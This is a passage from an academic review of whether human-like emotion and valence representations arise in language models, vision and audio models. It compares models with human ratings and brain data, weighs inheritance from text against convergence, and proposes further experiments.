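Comparing acts within one model also avoids the problem of general quality, because a weak model's overall error rate can't explain why it fails on some acts and not others. This approach also needs fewer models. With 300 test acts, a correlation of about .11 between *dᵢ* and *eᵢ* would be significant, while a comparison across 20 models would require .44. Researchers should repeat the analysis with differences in arousal and in something irrelevant, such as whether an act takes place indoors. They should also control for the error that kernel regression predicts from the model's overall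 similarities. If *b* then fell to zero, valence would add nothing to the general argument about similarity.

A correlation would not show that the difference in valence causes the errors. To test that, researchers could create the difference by training one copy of a model on stories in which hospital visits are delightful. As a control, they could train another copy on stories in which hospitals are always built of red brick, then teach both copies the same value. If the difference in valence causes the errors, only the first copy should become too approving of acts in hospitals, such as keeping a healthy patient in overnight.

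The acts would have to be difficult for current models to judge, since the models in Wynn and colleagues' test already made few mistakes. Some could be based on the kind of scene that Gemini misjudged on video, such as the kiss that turns into violence. Written versions could keep the affectionate gesture and change what follows, so that a model that relied on the gesture would get both the valence and the moral judgment wrong.

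## Can human-like emotion representations arise without a human body or brain?

A language model has no body, yet the main axis of Claude's emotion space broadly follows human ratings of valence. Claude's representations of emotions depend on arithmetic in computer chips, whereas a person's depend on neurons in a living body. They therefore have different substrates, the physical or computational media in which representations exist.

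A match between such different systems has three possible explanations. The model may have learned its arrangement of emotions from text people wrote and labels they gave to training examples. People and models may instead have reached the same arrangement separately because it is a good solution to a problem they share, as birds and bats both evolved wings. Or the two arrangements may differ in ways that the measure is too coarse to show, as with the imaginary Model B, which only separated positive emotions from negative ones.

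| Explanation | The match should be closest for | The match should change with |
|---|---|---|
| inheritance | whatever people often write about or label | the language and content of the training data |
| convergence | whatever helps with many tasks, even without human text | the system's abilities, tasks and needs |
| coarse measurement | broad contrasts, such as pleasant and unpleasant | the items and the metric |

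More than one explanation can be true. A model could learn the contrast between pleasant and unpleasant from text and still order the pleasant emotions differently from people, a difference that a coarse measure would miss.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, diagram the inheritance view as a set of arrows. One arrow leads from a person directly to the world, through experience, and another to written content and what it implies. A language model has no direct arrow to the world. Its route runs from human writing to tokens, then to a dataset and a trained network, whose output a person interprets. Floridi and colleagues conclude that models get around the problem of connecting symbols to things by using "pre-grounded human content". On this account, "funeral" has negative valence in a model because grieving people have written about funerals.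 The diagram makes the view precise but doesn't test it, because it assumes the model has no direct arrow to the world. It also fits text-trained models best, since a model trained on recordings learns some things that nobody put into words.

### One function, many physical bases

The convergence view relies on multiple realizability, the philosophical idea that one function can have many physical bases. A clock, for example, can keep time with a pendulum or a quartz crystal. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam applied the idea to pain. An octopus can probably feel pain although its brain is very unlike a human one, so pain can't be one particular kind of brain state. Putnam proposed that a state counts as pain because it results from damage and leads to distress and avoidance.

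William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that such examples compare minds loosely but brains in detail. They argued that octopus pain and human pain look like the same state only if we ignore their differences, and that the brains might look alike too if we ignored as much about them. Lawrence Shapiro added in 2000 that a difference in material matters only if it changes how the job gets done. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design remove a cork in the same way. Corkscrews with different mechanisms remove it in different ways, but they may have little else in common.

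Both objections apply to emotion maps. Claude and people arrange emotions in much the same way if we compare only which emotions are pleasant. A more detailed comparison can reveal differences even between two language models, since Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B reached similar valence scores at different depths. Whether a model and a person share "a representation of valence" therefore depends partly on how detailed the comparison is. Multiple realizability also shows only that another substrate could support a human-like representation, so experiments are needed to determine whether any model has one.

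### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known version of the convergence view is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow and learn from more data, approaching a shared model of reality whether they learn from text, images or sound. One suggested reason is that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to people. If images, text and brain activity all reflect the same reality, larger and more capable models should match brains better.

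Huh and colleagues' main evidence came from 1,024 pictures with captions. For each item *i*, they found the *k* nearest neighbours of the picture in a vision model (the set *Aᵢ*) and the *k* nearest neighbours of the caption in a language model (*Bᵢ*). The score is the share of neighbours that the two sets have in common,

*sᵢ* = |*Aᵢ* ∩ *Bᵢ*| / *k*,

averaged over all items. More capable language models scored higher.

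*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far more pictures to choose neighbours from. With 1,024 pictures and *k* = 10, one pair of text and image models scored .135, meaning they shared between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours. With 15 million pictures, the score fell to .008. Two vision models or two language models compared with each other still scored .35 to .62 on the larger collections, so size alone doesn't explain the drop. The score was stable when *k* was always set to 1% of the collection. Text and image models thus agree on broad categories but not on which items are closest within them. The paper also ranked language models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, and the newer ones didn't continue the upward trend.

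Some agreement about nearest neighbours remained after Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance. Koepke and colleagues point out that ten neighbours among about a thousand items is a coarse measure, so this agreement may also concern broad categories.

Agreement also depends on the metric. For photographs of objects with long captions, agreement between text and image models was 83 to 92% of the agreement between vision models when measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), but only 51 to 58% when measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA). The RSA score between text and images was highest, at .75, when Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest directions in each model, and fell to .55 as they added the rest. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what representations converge to, and *What Converges in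 the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) measures separately which items are neighbours and how far apart they are. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the training procedure can determine whether distances agree between two runs of a simple network.

Valence is a good candidate for the coarse structure that different models share, because it is usually the strongest axis in an emotion space. But a list of 45 emotion words, like a set of 1,024 pictures, offers few close alternatives, so the nearest neighbour of "joy" will be another pleasant word in almost any sensible system. A stricter test would use thousands of short texts about similar events, such as mild disappointments at work, and check whether people and models agree on which texts are most alike emotionally.

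### Whose reality?

Even if text and image models converged completely on a shared model of reality, they might still not match human valence, because valence depends on the perceiver. The shared model could include the shape and temperature of a dead rabbit, but the rabbit is disgusting to most people and food to a vulture. Koepke and colleagues draw on a related idea from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who argued that each species lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*, which consists of temperature differences for a tick and echoes for a bat.

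A network that learned only facts that hold for every observer would have no basis for representing weddings as more positive than funerals. It would have to either inherit that difference from human reactions in its data or have needs of its own that resemble human ones. Training on photographs doesn't exclude human reactions, because people chose what to photograph.

Systems could more plausibly converge on the function of valence. Anything that has to choose between very different actions benefits from a common scale of better and worse. Berg and Kaiser's results fit this idea. OLMo-2-32B already represented valence after learning to predict text, but mostly began to act on it when developers trained it to prefer some answers over others. However, the scale's contents came from human text.

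### What text teaches about the senses

Testing what a model can learn about perception from text clarifies how far inheritance can go. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how similar people would find pairs of colours, tastes and sounds. Four of the six "modalities" are aspects of hearing. The models received only written labels, such as a colour's code, and three human ratings as examples.

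Correlations with human similarity judgments were highest for pitch (.92), loudness (.89) and colour (.89), and lower for consonants (.57), taste (.54) and timbre (.42). Marjieh and colleagues had collected the pitch and consonant judgments recently, so the models couldn't have seen them in training. The correlations between two halves of the human raters were .90 for pitch and .46 for consonants. A perfect model could therefore have reached about .97 for pitch and .79 for consonants, by the Spearman–Brown variant used earlier. GPT-4 was close to that limit for pitch and further from it for consonants.

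People hear notes an octave apart as especially similar, and the models' similarity ratings also rose at exactly that distance. But when Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it mentioned octaves and frequency ratios. This suggests that GPT-4 was applying what people have written about hearing, which covers octaves much more than whether an oboe sounds more like a trumpet or a cello.

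A second experiment supports inheritance more directly. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue. Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same 330 colour codes in English and Russian and had it choose from 15 colour names. In Russian, it used the light-blue word, *goluboy*, as the main name for 33 colours and the dark-blue word, *siniy*, for 18. The figures for Russian speakers were 26 and 29. Because the codes were identical, the change in categories must have come from the language. A model's valence ratings of the same events might likewise differ between languages as their speakers' ratings do.

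*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) compared emotion with the senses directly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated 4,442 English words on 18 scales. Seven scales, including valence, arousal and imageability, came from the Glasgow Norms. The other 11 came from the Lancaster norms, in which people rate how strongly they experience something through each sense and through actions with each part of the body.

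| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | above .90 | above .90 |
| Median of the seven Glasgow scales | .64 | .77 |
| Median of the 11 sensory and motor scales | .35 | .57 |
| Vision | .27 | .76 |
| Foot and leg action | .38 | .58 |

The idea that models inherit valence from human writing explains this pattern better than the idea that they copied published ratings. People constantly write about whether things are good or bad, in reviews, complaints and thank-you notes, but they seldom write about how much a word's meaning involves the legs. Copying can't easily explain the pattern, because both sets of norms were public before the models came out and the models could have copied either. If representing valence required a body, valence should have been among the worst scales rather than the best.

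Xu and colleagues also compared individual runs of a model with individual people. On valence and arousal, both models agreed with individuals at least as closely as individuals agreed with one another. GPT-4 also did so for interoception, the sense of what is happening inside the body. A model without a body can therefore learn from text which words people associate with inner sensations.

It is unclear how much GPT-4 gained from training on images. Its improvements over GPT-3.5 were largest on the scales most closely related to vision, which Xu and colleagues regard as a sign of visual learning. But Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over the average of the other two models was about the same for colour (.15) as for pitch (.16) and taste (.16). GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in size and other aspects of training, so neither comparison isolates the effect of images.

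### Ratings and free descriptions

Rating tasks specify which property a model should consider. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested what models mention without that guidance. They asked 21 models for four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, inner states and emotion, social life, and verbal association. The human answers used for comparison came from an earlier study in German.

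All 21 models gave more verbal associations and fewer inner states and emotions than people did. Chlapanis and colleagues correlated how often people and models used each category for each word, then averaged the four correlations. The best model scored about .38, while two groups of people would correlate at about .97. GPT-5.4 scored .30, Claude Opus 4.6 .26 and Gemini 3.1 Pro .26. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people. In a second experiment with different words and categories, the best model scored .37, against a human limit of .92.

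The same models also rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, including emotion, polarity and morality. The best correlation was .76, against a human limit of .87, and larger models did better. The words and limits differ between the two tasks, so Chlapanis and colleagues also compared 93 words that appear in both. On these words, models reached 78% of the human limit for ratings but only 32% for free descriptions.

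Sorting the answers into categories is unlikely to have caused the gap. When two researchers sorted three models' answers by hand, the average correlation changed by only .014, although they agreed on just 69% of items. Training the models as assistants more plausibly contributed. Versions trained only to predict text gave answers moderately closer to people's, perhaps because assistants tend to answer questions about a word with something like a dictionary entry.

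The gap also doesn't show that models lack the information. In two Gemma 3 models, Chlapanis and colleagues found internal features that followed human ratings on most of the 14 scales, usually with correlations of .6 to .8. Strengthening one of these features raised the share of answers about inner states by 9.4 percentage points. The models apparently represent the link between a word and a feeling but seldom use it when describing the word. This would make sense if they learned emotion as one of many facts about words, whereas a person who thinks of "betrayal" may remember being betrayed.

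### Videos and the brain

A model might match human ratings by learning how people answer questionnaires. Brain recordings are a useful further test because very little of the text models learn from describes how a particular brain responds to a particular clip. Du and colleagues used fMRI scans of five people who had watched 2,180 of Cowen and Keltner's short videos. They asked Qwen2-VL, a fairly small vision-language model, which of three videos evoked a noticeably different emotion from the other two, and collected about 7.1 million answers. Llama-3.1, a larger model that received written descriptions instead of videos, gave about 5.5 million.

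From these choices, Du and colleagues calculated a list of 30 non-negative numbers, *x*, for each video. The list predicts the probability that a model will treat videos *i* and *j* as the matching pair and reject *k*:

*P* = exp(*xᵢ* · *xⱼ*) / [exp(*xᵢ* · *xⱼ*) + exp(*xᵢ* · *xₖ*) + exp(*xⱼ* · *xₖ*)].

Videos that score high on the same numbers are therefore likely to be paired. Most of the 30 numbers correlated with emotions people had reported, such as adoration for cute animals. Du and colleagues then used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare each model's layout with activity in small regions throughout the brain.

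Qwen2-VL's layout matched the brain better than Llama's did, and better than layouts based on human ratings, whether those used emotion categories, general scales or both. In some places, it scored 1.6 times as high as the best human layout. Du and colleagues conclude that rating scales distort emotion, that similarity judgments capture it more faithfully, and that a model needs sensory experience to match the brain.

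The human layouts were at a disadvantage, however. Du and colleagues simulated the human odd-one-out choices from each video's average ratings instead of asking people to choose, always rejecting the video whose ratings were least like the other two. The ratings also came from different people than those in the scanner. Giordano and colleagues compared each listener's brain activity with that listener's own judgments, which is a fairer test of self-report. Du and colleagues' study therefore shows that a model's similarity judgments can predict brain activity better than strangers' average ratings do, but not that the model captures a person's emotions better than that person could.

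The study scanned only five people, so it is also uncertain how well the result would hold for others. The pattern was consistent in all five, and each watched a very large number of videos, so random measurement error is a smaller concern than differences between people.

The most serious alternative explanation for Qwen2-VL's advantage over the emotion ratings is visual content. Two videos of snakes look alike as well as being frightening, and the brain responds to both similarities. Qwen2-VL saw the videos and was instructed to describe their content before judging the emotion, whereas a fear rating doesn't record what is on the screen. Qwen2-VL had a clear advantage in areas including high-level visual cortex and a region that responds to motion, which visual content could explain. But those areas also included the hippocampus and the temporoparietal junction, which is involved in understanding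 other people. A useful control would be to remove the similarities that an ordinary image-recognition network finds, then check whether Qwen2-VL still does better than the ratings.

The comparison with Llama doesn't isolate the effect of sensory experience either, because Llama and Qwen2-VL come from different companies, differ in size and received different input. Llama was given written descriptions of the clips, while Qwen2-VL was given the clips themselves. Clusters for erotic content and achievement appeared in Qwen2-VL's layout and in the one based on human emotion categories but not in Llama's, perhaps because the descriptions were too bland. Giving Qwen2-VL the same descriptions would show how much of its advantage came from its training and how much from the clips.

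### Stories, sounds and brainwaves

*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) shows that equally good predictions of brain activity can come from different underlying structures. Hong and colleagues used MEG to record the brain activity of a storyteller and 22 listeners. Twenty other people and five language models rated 766 words from the stories on ten properties, including emotion, which ran from very negative to very positive. The researchers then used the ratings to predict how the listeners' brain activity followed the storyteller's.

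Ratings from people and from all five models predicted this link about equally well overall. But a classifier using both location and timing in the brain could distinguish the human-based pattern from each model's. Emotion had the lowest overlap of the ten properties, and its overlap didn't increase from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, although it did for most of the other properties.

Hong and colleagues suggest that models capture emotion incompletely because they lack bodily and social experience, but their measure of overlap allows another interpretation. They divide the variance that human ratings explain by the variance that human and model ratings explain together. A low value therefore means that the model's emotion ratings explained some variance in the listeners' brain data that the human ratings did not. This could reflect a real aspect of emotion, or it could result from the analysis, which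 combined the ten human ratings into a single prediction before adding the model's. Either way, low overlap isn't evidence that the models' emotion ratings were worse.

Stronger evidence for convergence comes from models that learn without text. *Better audio representations are more brain-like* (Pepino, Riera and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 audio models with fMRI recordings of the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound, made while people listened to 165 everyday sounds, each two seconds long. Models that did better on six tasks involving speech, music and other sounds also matched the brain better, with correlations above .8.

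Pepino and colleagues then tracked one model, EnCodecMAE, during training. It learned only by filling in missing parts of recordings, with no brain data, yet its RSA score with the brain rose steadily. Convergence predicts this, and written descriptions of sound can't explain it. A version trained only on speech matched the brain less well than versions trained on music or on a mixture of sounds. Dasheng learned from far more audio than EnCodecMAE and did well on the tasks, but it matched the brain less well.

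None of this was about emotion, and a network could come to resemble auditory cortex by separating speech from rain without representing whether either is pleasant. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Toward a Realistic Encoding Model of Auditory Affective Understanding in the Brain*, which uses speech networks to predict how film audiences respond. Activations from the networks' middle layers predicted both arousal ratings and the similarity between viewers' brain responses better than those from the final layers did. But the study covered only arousal, which depends much more on simple properties of sound than valence does.

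Choi and Weber checked whether human EEG showed the V shape they had found in their language-model maps. They used recordings from 123 people who watched 28 clips meant to evoke four positive emotions, four negative ones or a neutral state. They again built the map from pairwise classifiers, and it had a similar V shape.

This similarity is a coarse measure. Any three distinct groups form a triangle on a flat map, and the triangle looks like a V if the neutral group is closer to the other two than they are to each other. Because there were only about three clips per emotion, the classifiers may also have recognised particular clips by their brightness or movement. Choi and Weber acknowledge that the result isn't evidence that brains and models encode emotion in the same way. They could test for a closer match by fitting the brain map directly to a model's map and checking whether individual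 emotions, such as tenderness and inspiration, fall in corresponding places.

### Shared structure and felt emotion

People who have been blind from birth can learn from language that orange is closer to red than to blue, so they know part of the structure of colour without having seen any. In the same way, a model could represent dread as closer to fear than to boredom without feeling any of them. Even a printed copy of Russell's circle has the right structure, so having that structure does not require feelings.

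What else a system would need depends on what an emotion is. Functionalists, following Putnam, hold that a state is an emotion if it plays the right role. Fear, for instance, follows signs of danger, draws attention to them, motivates escape and usually fades once the danger has passed. On this view, a human-like emotion map is relevant because emotions with similar roles should be close together. But the map is only a small part of the evidence, because the state should also respond to the system's own situation, influence many kinds of decision and last for a suitable time. Claude's emotion vectors do influence its decisions, but they track whichever emotion is relevant in the text, even if it belongs to a fictional character. Berg and Kaiser's models also learned to avoid a place about as readily from Maya's visits as from their own.

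On the embodied view, feeling depends on a body, so structure and role are not enough. William James argued in 1884 that an emotion is the feeling of bodily changes, and that without the pounding heart and shallow breath only a cold judgment would remain. Many modern versions emphasise interoception and the constant work of keeping a body alive, and treat valence as roughly the organism's feeling of how well that work is going. A language model has no body to keep alive, so on this view its valence axis would describe feelings it cannot have, however closely the axis matched human ratings.

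A functionalist can reply that the body affects feeling through signals to the brain, and that an artificial system could receive similar signals about its own condition. For example, a robot might monitor its battery and any damage, and change its plans, attention and memory when either gets worse. A functionalist could accept that this robot has something like distress. Someone who thinks feeling requires a living body would not, even if the robot's internal states were arranged exactly like a person's. Comparing emotion maps can't settle this disagreement, because both sides could accept the same results.

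### How to separate inheritance from convergence

If models converge on human-like valence as they become more capable, larger models should match people better, but the evidence for this is weak. Size made almost no difference to the valence correlation in the Gemma 2 models Hollowell tested, and it didn't improve the match for emotion in Hong and colleagues' brain data or for free descriptions in *The Grounding Gap*. Larger models did match human ratings better in *The Grounding Gap*, but inheritance from human writing could also explain this, because a larger model can remember more of that writing. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to vary what models learn from as well as their size.

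One test would be to remove emotional language from a model's training text but keep descriptions of what people do. The text could still report that a man crossed the road to avoid a dog, or that a couple returned to the same restaurant every year, but not that anyone was afraid or happy. If the model's main valence axis disappeared, that would suggest the axis had depended on emotional vocabulary. If it remained and still matched human ratings, the model must have derived valence from descriptions of behaviour. The information would still come from people, but the model would have reconstructed the axis instead of copying it from emotional language.

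Researchers could also limit the role of human data by training an audio network like EnCodecMAE on sounds of weather, machines and animals, with no speech or music, and then playing it the wordless voices from Giordano and colleagues' study. They would need to find the network's main axes without human ratings, since a probe trained on ratings would introduce the way people arrange emotions. They would also need to compare voices with similar arousal, because a network could separate screams from sighs by loudness alone. If an axis from pleasant to unpleasant still appeared and grew clearer during training, inheritance from human data could hardly explain it.

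Simulated creatures with their own needs would provide the clearest test. Suppose two groups live in the same virtual world with no human text or labels to learn from, but one gains energy from sunlight and the other overheats in it. If valence is a common solution to the problem of choosing, both groups should develop an internal scale of better and worse, with sunlight at the better end for the first group and the worse end for the second. Researchers could then give a third group needs closer to human ones, such as avoiding injury, finding food and keeping companions. If its internal states also separated something like fear from something like grief, much of the structure of human emotion could arise without human data. If it developed only a scale of better and worse, convergence could explain a valence axis, but models would probably still need human data to learn the rest of that structure.
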